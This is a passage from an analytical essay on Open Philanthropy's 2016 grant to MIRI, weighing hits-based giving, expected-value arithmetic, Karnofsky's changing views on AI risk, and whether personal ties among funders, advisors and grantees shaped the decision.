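A funder can be right to support a project it expects to fail, if success would be valuable enough. On this view, Open Philanthropy's low opinion of MIRI's research did not rule out the grant. Advanced AI might affect everyone, few people worked full time on its risks, and Open Philanthropy knew that it might have misjudged research that hardly anyone was qualified to assess. The grant was also small. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* that Open Philanthropy expected to finish investigating more than $100 million of grants that year. MIRI's $500,000 was less than half a percent of that total.

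### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky set out the general theory, which he called hits-based giving, in an essay Open Philanthropy published in 2016. A funder supports many projects that are likely to fail and expects a few enormous successes to make up for the rest. Venture capitalists invest in new companies on the same principle. Karnofsky was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure.

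Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of a grant is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For the risky grant this is 0.1 × 5,000, or 500 deaths prevented, the same as for the safe one, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either. Karnofsky thought risky grants would often do better in practice, because governments have to justify their spending to a wide audience and companies have to make a profit, which leaves many unproven ideas to philanthropists.

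Holden Karnofsky argued from the history of philanthropy that one very large success can make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on better crops for poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution and, by some estimates, saved over a billion people from starvation. In the 1950s the women's rights activist Katharine McCormick funded the research behind the contraceptive pill with a cheque for $40,000 (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*).

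Famous successes are easier to find than forgotten failures, so a list of successes can make risky giving look better than it is. Karnofsky acknowledged this survivorship bias, but answered that his examples didn't come from a huge pool, since these donors were probably already among the most prominent in their fields. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't show how often risky grants succeed.

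Karnofsky judged each rule for choosing grants by whether it would have ruled out the biggest successes. He therefore didn't require strong evidence, because a funder who waits for it will mostly support ideas that others have already explored. He also didn't defer to experts or conventional wisdom, since changing expert opinion on an important subject could be a great success. He didn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, or to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. But he wanted funders to study the case against their own ideas, admit their doubts openly and consider how much damage a project could do.

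Open Philanthropy never mentioned hits-based giving in its explanation of the MIRI grant, but it is reasonable to infer a connection. Karnofsky was one of the three people whose judgements the explanation reflects. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), published in September 2016, the month after the grant, described hits-based philanthropy as a matter of judgement calls and defended the funder's new interest in AI risk. The grant also fits the hits-based approach because MIRI could spend the money as it liked, traditional funders were unlikely to provide it, and Open Philanthropy was frank about its doubts.

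The grant differed in one important way from Karnofsky's ideal, which began with a trusted staff member who knew a subject deeply and was very excited about somebody whose approach few others appreciated. Daniel Dewey had spent 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda, but the published explanation, which reflects his judgement too, describes the funder as unconvinced. Karnofsky's essay explains why a funder might support an idea that it believes in and other people doubt, but here the funder itself had doubts.

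Open Philanthropy developed a way to fund work that its leaders were not convinced by, which Karnofsky explained in the 2018 interview that Wiblin and Harris published. He and Cari Tuna, who approved the grants, wanted to be persuaded of the case for half of each program officer's grants, measured in dollars. For another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% needed only a short email, unless the approvers saw a serious risk. This arrangement relies on an officer who knows more and is more enthusiastic than the approvers. It wouldn't have helped MIRI much, because the officers who investigated it shared Karnofsky's reservations.

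### Why missing endorsements stopped counting against MIRI

A better reason for Open Philanthropy to distrust its low opinion of MIRI was that Karnofsky believed he had misread the evidence about the institute once before.

Holden Karnofsky first heard the institute's ideas in 2007. He found them interesting but felt unqualified to judge them, so he gave most weight to the lack of impressive endorsements. He assumed that people who understood the subject had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. In an early statement of his view, published by GiveWell (2010), he took the risks of AI seriously but didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell (2011) later released an exchange in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered him an endorsement. Tallinn said that Moshe Looks, a leading AI developer at Google, had urged others in the field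 to listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

This didn't satisfy Karnofsky. In May 2012 he published his full case against the institute, which then hoped to work out how to give a superhumanly intelligent AI goals that were safe for humanity. It called such goals "Friendly". Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, made three main objections:

- Anyone who switched on an all-powerful AI with supposedly Friendly goals would be staking the world on an untested theory. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 highly capable people had checked the theory first.
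- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve goals. Karnofsky thought it could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the user to decide whether to take it.
- The institute's theory would matter only if AI developed in one particular way. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that it would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

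Karnofsky also doubted the organisation itself. He thought it published little and avoided tests of its ability, and he still saw no impressive endorsements. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He concluded that donors would probably do more for its mission by withholding their money, though he found the case for giving it some funding stronger than the case for giving it as much as it already had.

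Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens harm so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify paying. The institute's most prominent figures rejected the argument too. Karnofsky also denied that a donor should support an organisation just because it was the only one working on an important cause. This is in some tension with one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the 2016 grant, that MIRI already specialised in AI risk and had room for more money.

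In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky explained that his view changed after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in MIRI's questions or were afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and didn't necessarily have specific reasons to dismiss the risks.

The biggest change came in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI more capable than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought it made much the same argument as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of praise, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that value alignment was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published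 criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher use the distinction he had drawn between tools and agents. Many of the book's points also seemed new to people in the field, who, as far as he could tell, had no strong unstated counterarguments.

He made up his mind after hearing reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools. He had come to believe that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about those risks than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. In future, he would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument.

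This is a good reason to take MIRI's warnings seriously, but it offers less support for the research. In 2012 Karnofsky had to guess why experts were silent, and he later found that many had never considered the question. By August 2016 a dozen reviewers had studied particular pieces of MIRI's work and given their views. Criticism from people who have read a paper is much better evidence of its quality than silence from people who haven't. Karnofsky's point about expertise weakens any judgement of the work's relevance, because nobody can say with authority which mathematics will matter to AI that doesn't exist yet. But it gives much less reason to doubt a specialist who finds a gap in a proof.

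### Whether any expert agreed

Karnofsky wrote in his essay on hits-based giving that it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with the funder, defining experts broadly as people with a great deal of experience of the issue. For the MIRI grant, the most obvious candidate for such an expert was Paul Christiano, who tended to be the most optimistic of the technical advisors. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand value alignment better than the others and have a better sense of how MIRI's work could help.

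That only compares Christiano with three other people. He may have been sceptical too, only less so than the others, and Open Philanthropy didn't report whether he thought the research deserved funding on its merits. The published reviews are anonymous, so they don't establish his view either.

MIRI's own researchers believed in their work, and they had as much experience of the issue as anyone. But grantees' staff usually believe in their own work, so almost any grant would pass a test of expert support if they counted as experts.

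The warning applies less to the grant than to the research. Open Philanthropy largely shared its advisors' reservations about agent foundations, so it was not overruling them. The advisors also generally agreed that MIRI should receive some money in recognition of its early writing on value alignment. The grant therefore passes Karnofsky's test, but mainly because of work MIRI had already done.

### How likely a success would have to be

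Open Philanthropy did not publish an estimate of the grant's expected value. Karnofsky doubted that explicit numbers were a good way to address the worry that his unconventional bets rested on some fundamental mistake. Still, a simple calculation shows what a supporter of the grant has to believe.

In Karnofsky's example, each grant costs $2,000 for every death it is expected to prevent. This roughly matches GiveWell's estimate, which he cited in the 2018 interview, that donors could prevent an infant's death for a few thousand dollars. At $2,000 per death, a $500,000 grant has to prevent 250 deaths on average. Let V be the number of deaths that a success would prevent, and p the amount by which the grant raises the chance of that success. The grant is worthwhile if p × V is at least 250, so p must be at least 250/V.

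Open Philanthropy hoped to do better than GiveWell's charities, and Karnofsky thought it might later find ways to spend its money that did five times as much good. So the last column of this table uses a stricter price of $400.

| Assumed size of a success | Chance needed at $2,000 per death prevented | Chance needed at $400 per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 deaths prevented | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |
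| 1 million deaths prevented | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Everyone alive in 2016 saved (about 7.4 billion people) | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 6 million |
| 10 quadrillion future lives made possible | 1 in 40 trillion | 1 in 8 trillion |

Whether the grant was worth making depends far more on the assumed value of success than on the size of the grant. Someone who counts every future generation can justify it with almost any chance of success above zero. But they could justify almost any other attempt to prevent human extinction the same way, so the calculation wouldn't help them choose between them.

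This comes close to the argument that Karnofsky had rejected in 2012. By 2016 he believed that key MIRI staff didn't rely on it. They generally expected to show that the important scenarios had a probability of at least 1%, or even 10%. Karnofsky himself saw at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, but that estimate doesn't cover how likely a grant to MIRI was to change what happened next.

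Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, and a one in 1,000 chance that a completed agent foundations programme would prevent it. Suppose also that the programme would cost $100 million, so that $500,000 pays for 0.5% of it and counts for the same share of its effect. Multiplying the three numbers gives a one in 20 million chance that the grant prevents the catastrophe. The grant would then prevent 370 deaths on average, at about $1,350 each, which is better than the $2,000 standard. If any one of the three numbers were ten times smaller, the cost per death prevented would be about $13,500 and the grant would miss the standard. Nobody in 2016 could have estimated the programme's chance of preventing a catastrophe to within a factor of ten.

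The calculation also leaves out harm. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had put some researchers off AI safety, and more money might have worsened the problem. In the 2018 interview, Karnofsky said that people in nanotechnology, and he thought in cryonics too, had generated publicity without building strong connections to scientists, and had made certain topics almost impossible to study in academia. Suppose the grant had one chance in 20 million of preventing the catastrophe but one in 25 million of causing it. The net benefit would be one chance in 100 million, or 74 expected deaths prevented at nearly $6,800 each. With probabilities this small, a slight error in estimating the harm can reverse the result.

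The case for the grant is stronger if it includes smaller, more likely successes. MIRI might train people who later did important work elsewhere, or identify a problem that others solved. Open Philanthropy thought that supporting MIRI would increase the number of safety researchers, generally without drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI laboratories. If a success of this kind were worth as much as preventing 5,000 deaths, a 1 in 20 chance of it would be enough to justify the grant.

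Odds of that order also suit a portfolio of grants. If a funder makes ten independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will succeed. A funder whose grants each have a one-in-20-million chance will almost certainly never see a success.

The stakes of AI risk don't explain why MIRI should get money that could go to other work on the same risk, because a funder should prefer whichever project reduces the risk more per dollar. Open Philanthropy thought other research was more promising than agent foundations. The best answer to this objection is that the grant probably didn't displace a better one. Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy was well below its annual budget of 5% of its available capital, and that he hadn't yet seen many opportunities to spend money on AI risk. The $500,000 therefore had to do more good than the same money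 would have done if kept for later.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid a third of the larger sum

The size of the grant is hard to explain as a bet. Open Philanthropy considered $1.5 million a year and chose $500,000 to "signal our attitude". A funder maximising expected value would normally keep giving until the next dollar could do more good elsewhere. It might stop at $500,000 if MIRI's first half million was much more useful than the next million, but Open Philanthropy didn't argue this. Its doubts about the research were as much a reason not to fund MIRI's existing researchers as not to fund additional ones.

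Open Philanthropy may have been paying to learn. Karnofsky wrote that the organization cared less about cost-effectiveness when a grant added to its knowledge. It expected to ask MIRI's staff for much more of their time, and a small grant might secure their cooperation just as well as a large one would. It also wanted to see the written account of logical induction and the first results of the machine learning agenda. But MIRI had enough money in reserve to continue without the grant, so most of this evidence would probably have appeared anyway.

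A small grant also kept open the option of giving more. Open Philanthropy expected to increase its support if a stronger case for the research emerged, and Karnofsky generally wanted to avoid large commitments that the funder might regret. Suppose there is a one in five chance that MIRI's research will prove to be worth three times its cost, and that otherwise it is worth nothing. Suppose too that the funder will find out after a year. It could then follow one of these plans:

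- **Commit $3 million for two years immediately.** The average benefit is one fifth of $9 million, or $1.8 million, so the funder loses $1.2 million on average.
- **Give $500,000, and another $2.5 million only if the news is good.** The average benefit is still $1.8 million, but the average cost falls to $1 million. The funder gains $800,000.
- **Give nothing until the news arrives, and then $3 million if it is good.** The average cost is only $600,000, so the funder gains $1.2 million.

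A small first grant is much better than a large commitment, but waiting is better still if the research will go ahead without the grant and remain just as valuable. The small grant is the best option only if waiting would lead MIRI to produce less evidence or lose people and opportunities. Open Philanthropy also expected most of its questions to take more than a year to answer, so it would probably have to pay more than once before it learned much.

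The remaining reply is that the signal a grant sends has consequences. Karnofsky wrote that "money speaks louder than words", and that a grant sends a signal whatever the funder writes about it. A grant of $1.5 million a year could have looked like an endorsement of agent foundations to other donors and to the AI researchers MIRI had put off. A refusal after such a long review could have suggested that MIRI had no value, which Open Philanthropy didn't believe. Karnofsky also didn't want Open Philanthropy to become known for filling the whole funding gap of every good organisation, because other donors might then stay away from the causes it supported. A funder maximising expected value should take these reactions into account.

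This is the most convincing explanation because it is closest to the one Open Philanthropy gave for the amount, but it can't justify the grant alone. Karnofsky wrote that such benefits might matter in a borderline case, but that Open Philanthropy wouldn't make a grant just to obtain them. In choosing the amount, Open Philanthropy also considered what it expected to give fairly strong academics. The $500,000 therefore seems to reflect a judgment of MIRI's quality more than a calculation of what another dollar would achieve.

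### Payment for past work

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to recognise MIRI's early work on value alignment and to compensate its staff for the time they had spent on the review. Those reasons did not depend on whether the research would succeed.

Payment for staff time could account for much of the grant. If MIRI put in three times the usual effort, and Open Philanthropy paid GiveWell's rate of $100,000 for the usual effort, the review would have been worth $300,000. The other reasons for the grant would then have to justify only $200,000. At $2,000 per death prevented, a bet of that size has to prevent 100 deaths. Open Philanthropy didn't divide the grant this way, but any such division makes the bet smaller and easier to defend.

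Open Philanthropy treated MIRI's record as evidence about the future, because an organisation that has produced unexpected benefits might do so again. It didn't argue that rewarding past work might encourage others to take up neglected problems. By 2016 Karnofsky thought effective altruists' early concern about AI risk, in which MIRI had been prominent, was a serious candidate for a "hit", though far from a settled case. Yet he had examined MIRI while much of that work was under way and had advised donors not to fund it. This suggests that MIRI's value might again be hard to see in advance. To a believer in hits-based giving, that is probably the best argument for the grant.

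MIRI's record is a better reason to bet a modest sum on its staff, to spend as they chose, than to bet on agent foundations in particular. MIRI had noticed a problem early, explained it and helped persuade others to care, but in 2013 it turned from that kind of work to mathematics. Its earlier success is some evidence that its staff could tell which problems would matter, and this might extend to the problems of agent foundations, but it is little evidence of whether they could solve them.

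## The case that it favoured a familiar circle

MIRI's record may justify a bet on its staff, but that bet depends on the funder's judgement of them. Some of Open Philanthropy's staff knew MIRI's people socially as well as professionally. A critic could argue that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt because of these ties, and that an unfamiliar organisation with the same reviews would have received much less or nothing.

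No critic seems to have published the charge that the 2016 grant favoured a familiar circle, so the case has to be reconstructed, mostly from Open Philanthropy's own documents. The closest criticism from a named critic concerned a different grant. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Ben Hoffman objected to the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2017 to OpenAI, a laboratory developing advanced AI. He thought that OpenAI drew attention and resources away from organisations working on the alignment of superintelligent AI, such as MIRI, and pointed out that its grant was larger than MIRI's. Hoffman had worked at GiveWell and had shared a house with Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. If anything, his complaint was that Open Philanthropy had favoured OpenAI over MIRI when it should have done the reverse.

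### Who knew whom

In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy openly placed both MIRI and itself in the effective altruism community, and called MIRI "particularly well-aligned with our values". MIRI (2016) wrote that years of conversations with researchers at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had helped it refine its views and arguments. In one of these conversations, in October 2013, Holden Karnofsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt and Amodei later reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI when the conversation took place, later went to work for GiveWell.

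The fullest surviving account of the personal ties concerns another grant, Open Philanthropy's 2015 contribution to a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had received two proposals on MIRI's behalf. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that Soares shared a house with two of GiveWell's research analysts, Hoffman and Helen Toner, and had social ties to several other staff. It also described the backgrounds of Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, who would investigate MIRI a year later. Beckstead had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and was still a research associate there. Dewey, then a research fellow at FHI, was Beckstead's friend and former colleague.

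Karnofsky also had a close tie to Beckstead. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that they were housemates and that Beckstead had much stronger connections to the effective altruism community than he did. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his warmer view of that community. He reported little social contact with its other members.

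The MIRI grant apparently had a disclosure of its own, which Open Philanthropy's page no longer contains. The evidence comes from a user of the code-sharing site GitHub. riceissa (2017) published extracts from a database of Open Philanthropy's grants and the relationship disclosures attached to them, dated August 11, 2017. For the MIRI grant, the extracts name six people on the funder's side:

- Beckstead and Dewey, who investigated the grant
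- Paul Christiano and Steinhardt, two of the four technical advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers
- Muehlhauser and Toner, who worked for GiveWell

The extracts give some idea of how many ties there were, but don't describe them. The database has 12 entries for August 2016, when the MIRI grant was the only one with a disclosure. Christiano has five entries in all, for grants to OpenAI ($30 million), MIRI ($500,000) and a mathematics summer programme called SPARC ($304,000). The amounts add up to $31,804,000, which is only possible if one entry is for OpenAI, one for SPARC and three for MIRI. The same arithmetic gives Steinhardt two entries for MIRI. Four other people have one each, and three entries have no name on the funder's side. If each entry stands for one relationship, which seems likely, Christiano had more recorded ties to MIRI than anyone else involved in the review. He was also the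 advisor who tended to be most optimistic about its work.

### Karnofsky's defence of working with friends

In his Open Philanthropy essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky explained why the organisation did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. When a funder sees an issue differently from most people, the most helpful people will often be those who share its view. They may form an "echo chamber", reinforcing one another's views and hearing too few objections. Open Philanthropy made this more likely by hiring specialists for their strong connections, so its program officers were sometimes friends of the people best suited to receive grants.

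Karnofsky accepted that these relationships greatly raised the risk of bias, but he thought it would be worse to exclude friends from giving advice or asking for money. He had become friends with people because they shared his values and way of reasoning, and they included some of the people whose opinions he valued most. If even one of the rare great successes came from a friend, missing it because of a strict rule could do more harm than the weak grants the rule prevented.

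This argument fits the MIRI grant poorly. Karnofsky was defending grants that many of his friends strongly supported and that interested few other people. Open Philanthropy's advisors were mostly sceptical of MIRI's research, so a ban on friends' advice would have excluded little enthusiasm for it, though it would have excluded some of the people who agreed that MIRI deserved money for its earlier work.

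The essay lists five safeguards, and the published record shows roughly how far Open Philanthropy applied each of them to MIRI.

| Safeguard | The MIRI grant |
|---|---|
| Tell decision-makers about relevant connections | Six people appear in the disclosure that riceissa recorded |
| Look for other viewpoints and the best counter-arguments | Eight outside academics reviewed the research, but were not asked about its relevance to AI risk |
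| Have key staff understand the issues themselves | Dewey spent about 100 hours on the research agenda |
| Ask how relationships might distort judgement | Open Philanthropy avoided older papers on which Christiano might have worked; it published nothing else on this point |
| Consult staff who have no relevant ties | The recorded disclosure doesn't name Karnofsky, Amodei or Christopher Olah |

Open Philanthropy took most of these steps seriously, but none of them required anyone with a tie to MIRI to stand aside. Both investigators appear in the recorded disclosure. Open Philanthropy's later conflict-of-interest policy is stricter. It says that under this policy investigators update a list of their interests at least once a year, and the legal team identifies material conflicts. Depending on the case, an investigator may have to tell the other approvers, accept an independent reviewer or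 withdraw.

### The end of public disclosure

In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website because, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important to the case for a grant. Investigators still had to disclose their ties internally before anyone approved a grant. According to a footnote in Karnofsky's 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy updated the text to match the new practice, so the version now online differs slightly from the original.

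Vipul Naik, who has written often about Open Philanthropy, posted about the change on Facebook on August 30. Two months after the change, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with a much larger grant, and Beckstead was again the investigator. The announcement of that grant did not show which relationships the approvers had considered.

Open Philanthropy also stopped writing in depth about most grants by default after September 2016. Its long account of MIRI's weaknesses therefore dates from near the end of an unusually open period.

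The policy change covered every field in which Open Philanthropy worked, and nothing suggests that the funder made it to protect MIRI. Relationships were especially common in AI, however. A second list by riceissa (2017) classifies 202 of the funder's grants by field and marks those that carried a relationship disclosure. Six of the 11 grants for AI risk had one, compared with 20 of the other 191, or about a tenth. A small field could produce this pattern without any favouritism, because most people in it would know each other. But the pattern also means that the public lost the most information about grants in the field where ties were most common.

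### Personal favour

Open Philanthropy's conduct fits poorly with the crudest version of the charge, that its people wanted to help their friends. It commissioned reviews from academics who had no evident reason to be kind to MIRI, published most of those reviews and refused the larger grant. MIRI might have raised more from other donors if Open Philanthropy had given it nothing and kept quiet.

The advisors' ties to MIRI don't seem to have made them lenient either. Three of the four advisors wrote the published internal reviews, and the recorded disclosure names two of the four as having ties, so at least one of those middling or poor ratings came from someone with a tie to MIRI. The reviews are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether the advisors with ties were kinder on average.

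The final decision also involved people with no recorded ties to MIRI. Neither Karnofsky nor Cari Tuna, who had to approve the grant, appears in the disclosure, and Karnofsky had once publicly criticised the institute.

These replies are strong, but they mostly concern the review, and favouritism could still have affected the later decision about how to respond to its disappointing result. Open Philanthropy considered a wide range of sums defensible, so personal feeling could have influenced the choice without anyone noticing. Refusing all support after such a long examination would have been awkward among people who shared friends and sometimes houses. A third of the larger annual sum is about what one would expect from either a funder trying to avoid a rupture or one with honestly mixed views, so the amount doesn't show which explanation is right.

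It is more plausible that the people involved judged MIRI sincerely, from assumptions they already shared with it, than that they acted out of friendship. No document shows that friendship was the motive, and the reviews would have been an elaborate way to hide it.

### Shared beliefs mistaken for merit

A group can favour its own members without anyone intending to. If a funder and a grantee start from the same beliefs, the funder will find the grantee's arguments sensible, its priorities well chosen and its past statements far-sighted. Karnofsky once had a similar worry. When he first met the people who later formed the effective altruism community, he liked their style of argument, but suspected that he and they gave too much weight to arguments in that style. He tried instead to become more like people with concrete achievements.

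By 2016 he had come to see the community as Open Philanthropy's natural "peer group". He wrote that one of the best things a philanthropist could do was give open-ended support to people who deeply shared the philanthropist's values. This makes practical sense, because a donor who gives unrestricted money takes less risk if the recipient wants the same results. Almost any foundation would count agreement about goals in an applicant's favour.

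MIRI and Open Philanthropy shared factual beliefs as well as a concern for the long-term effects of AI. Both thought that the danger was serious and that few people were working on it. Open Philanthropy rewarded MIRI for having described the value alignment problem early, which was an achievement if the problem is as important as both organisations believed. Someone who thought the danger imaginary would conclude that MIRI had only spread a mistake, and that the grant was paying it to spread the mistake further.

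Agreement is also weaker evidence when the people who agree are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three advisors each answer a type of question correctly 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 78% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time, no better than a single advisor, if they all rely on the same arguments and make the same mistakes. The advisors and decision-makers who agreed that MIRI's early work deserved some money had similar interests, and some had worked with one another, so their consensus is weaker evidence than the same verdict from strangers would be.

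On the research itself, though, the advisors' shared beliefs counted against MIRI. All four had contributed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper about safety problems that could arise in machine learning systems. They agreed with MIRI that advanced AI could be dangerous but disagreed about what to do, a disagreement that would be unusual in an echo chamber.

The weak point is that Open Philanthropy sought outside opinions only on the research, which counted against the grant. As far as the published account shows, it sought none on the reasons in MIRI's favour, such as its influence on other people, its early writing and the value of having pessimists in the field. It could have asked AI researchers who doubted the whole subject whether MIRI had helped or harmed it. Their answers might have been unflattering, but they would have shown whether the case for the grant could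 persuade anyone who did not already share its premises.

### Reasons that a stranger could not meet

Even an unbiased funder can set criteria that only people it knows are likely to meet. But some of Open Philanthropy's reasons could have applied to any group that worked only on AI risk, such as being ready to use more money, adding researchers to the field, or showing signs of improvement. A university team with unusual ideas might have contributed as much intellectual diversity as MIRI did.

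Counting MIRI's 2001 writing on value alignment in its favour isn't unfair just because nobody starting in 2016 could have matched it. Prizes for discoveries also exclude latecomers. MIRI earned its priority by working on the problem when few others took it seriously. In principle an academic could have done the same, but academics lacked interest in the subject, which Open Philanthropy did not cause.

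The credit MIRI received for helping other organisations is more troubling. Open Philanthropy had only just begun to fund the two grantees it cited, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. According to riceissa's extracts, it gave $304,000 for SPARC in May 2016 and $1,035,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality in July, a month before the MIRI grant. The SPARC disclosure named Christiano, Steinhardt, Beckstead, Muehlhauser and Toner, five of the six people in the MIRI disclosure, together with Karnofsky.

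If these organisations did valuable work, MIRI deserved some credit for helping them begin. But Open Philanthropy's decision to fund them is not independent evidence that their work was valuable. The same people helped make several of these judgements, so each grant made the next seem better justified. An outsider who had trained gifted students elsewhere might have done as much good, but Open Philanthropy would have been less likely to hear about it.

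The payment for taking part in the review has a similar effect. A stranger who went through the same process would presumably have deserved the same payment, but Open Philanthropy had to choose whom to examine so closely, and it was already in regular conversation with MIRI. It also expected to ask MIRI's staff for advice about pitfalls in its own AI work, which would make MIRI an advisor as well as an applicant. Open Philanthropy had noticed the difficulty with this combination in its dealings with FLI, which had reason as a partner to share the weaknesses of the proposals it received, but also had reason to make them look good because it was seeking money.

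A funder may reasonably care about a grantee's record, shared goals and useful advice. But a long acquaintance helps with all three, and Open Philanthropy did not say how much of the $500,000 depended on each. Critics who say the grant favoured a familiar circle have little to complain about if most of the money was for MIRI's early work on value alignment, but they have a much better case if shared membership of a movement was the deciding factor.

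### How other AI grants compare

The best test would be to compare MIRI with an outsider whose research received the same reviews and who then asked Open Philanthropy for general support. No such case is on record. Lists of grants show only successful applicants, and Open Philanthropy could not publish the proposals that failed in FLI's competition. But its other early grants for AI risk give some idea of the terms it offered people with and without recorded ties.

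| Grant | Amount | Form of support | People on the funder's side in the recorded disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI research competition, August 2015 | $1,186,000 | Added to a fund for projects chosen by a panel | Beckstead, Muehlhauser, Toner, Hoffman and at least one unnamed entry |
| FLI, March 2016 | $100,000 | General support | None recorded |
| MIRI, August 2016 | $500,000 | General support | Beckstead, Dewey, Christiano, Steinhardt, Muehlhauser, Toner and three unnamed entries |
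| Center for Human-Compatible AI, August 2016 | $5,555,550 | University research centre | None recorded |
| OpenAI, March 2017 | $30,000,000 | General support, with a seat on the board | Karnofsky, Amodei, Christiano |

The FLI competition is the most useful comparison, because strangers could enter it. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI planned to award about $6 million of it in the first round. Nearly 300 applicants entered and 37 projects won. According to GiveWell, Howie Lempel, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help. The staff concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects without money, and added enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

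Most of the competition's entrants had to accept tighter terms than MIRI did in 2016. The awards totalled about $7.2 million and averaged $194,000, for projects lasting up to three years. The rules limited overheads to 15%, and FLI advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought pressure to keep budgets low might have been one cause. MIRI's $500,000 was unrestricted and covered a single year.

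A year before Open Philanthropy's grant, the competition's panel also chose a MIRI proposal as one of its 37 winners. The proposal, by Benya Fallenstein, was about keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. About seven in eight applicants were unsuccessful, and Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged on quality, without undue preference for either academics or the existing AI safety field. This weakens the idea that MIRI could get money only from friends.

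However, even this open competition in AI safety drew its judges and entrants from a small circle. Amodei, one of those friends, joined the panel, as Open Philanthropy reported in its later review of the grant. GiveWell did not disclose this, but it did disclose that Dewey was heavily involved in running the competition and that one applicant was a paid scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.

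Open Philanthropy also gave FLI $100,000 in general support in March 2016 because it was impressed by FLI's past work, though it expressed some reservations about FLI's current plans. MIRI was therefore not the only organisation to receive unrestricted money because of its record despite doubts about what it would do next. But MIRI received five times as much, even though Open Philanthropy's doubts about it concerned its core activity.

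In the same month as MIRI's grant, Open Philanthropy gave 11 times as much to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by the academic Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. riceissa's list marks no disclosure for the centre's grant. The people involved may still have known each other, and Open Philanthropy had dealt with Russell before, but personal ties to its staff were clearly not a condition of large grants. Russell was an eminent researcher, though, so his success is little evidence of how the funder would have treated an obscure one with poor reviews.

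OpenAI would be a more obvious target than MIRI for a critic who accused Open Philanthropy of favouring its circle. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI 60 times as much and described the grant as the start of a partnership, in which Karnofsky would join the board and help to oversee safety. The grant made up more than two-thirds of the money for AI risk on riceissa's list. Its disclosure named Open Philanthropy's executive director and two of the four advisors who had reviewed MIRI. By comparison, MIRI received a small sum after an unusually thorough review, and its closest contacts at Open Philanthropy either could not get it more or did not try.

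Open Philanthropy said it did not think that MIRI's research alone was worth $500,000, which suggests that an outsider with the same papers and reviews, and nothing else to offer, would have received less. The HOL paper might still have won a project grant because its reviews were better, but the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* would have been a poor basis for any award.

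Open Philanthropy would have found it harder to turn down an outsider whose record matched MIRI's outside research, and the documents don't show that it would have done so. But it might never have noticed such a person, and few unknown researchers could expect a funder to study their ideas as thoroughly as Open Philanthropy studied MIRI's. MIRI got that attention partly because it had been arguing with Karnofsky for years. The attention gave MIRI a better chance of being understood and a claim to payment for its time.

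## The case that the reviews measured the wrong thing

MIRI's leaders thought that even someone who carefully read one of the reviewed papers in isolation would mostly learn how hard its theorems were to prove, which they believed had little to do with the paper's value. If they were right, Open Philanthropy could have treated MIRI fairly and still learned little from the low marks.

### Ideas that look easy afterwards

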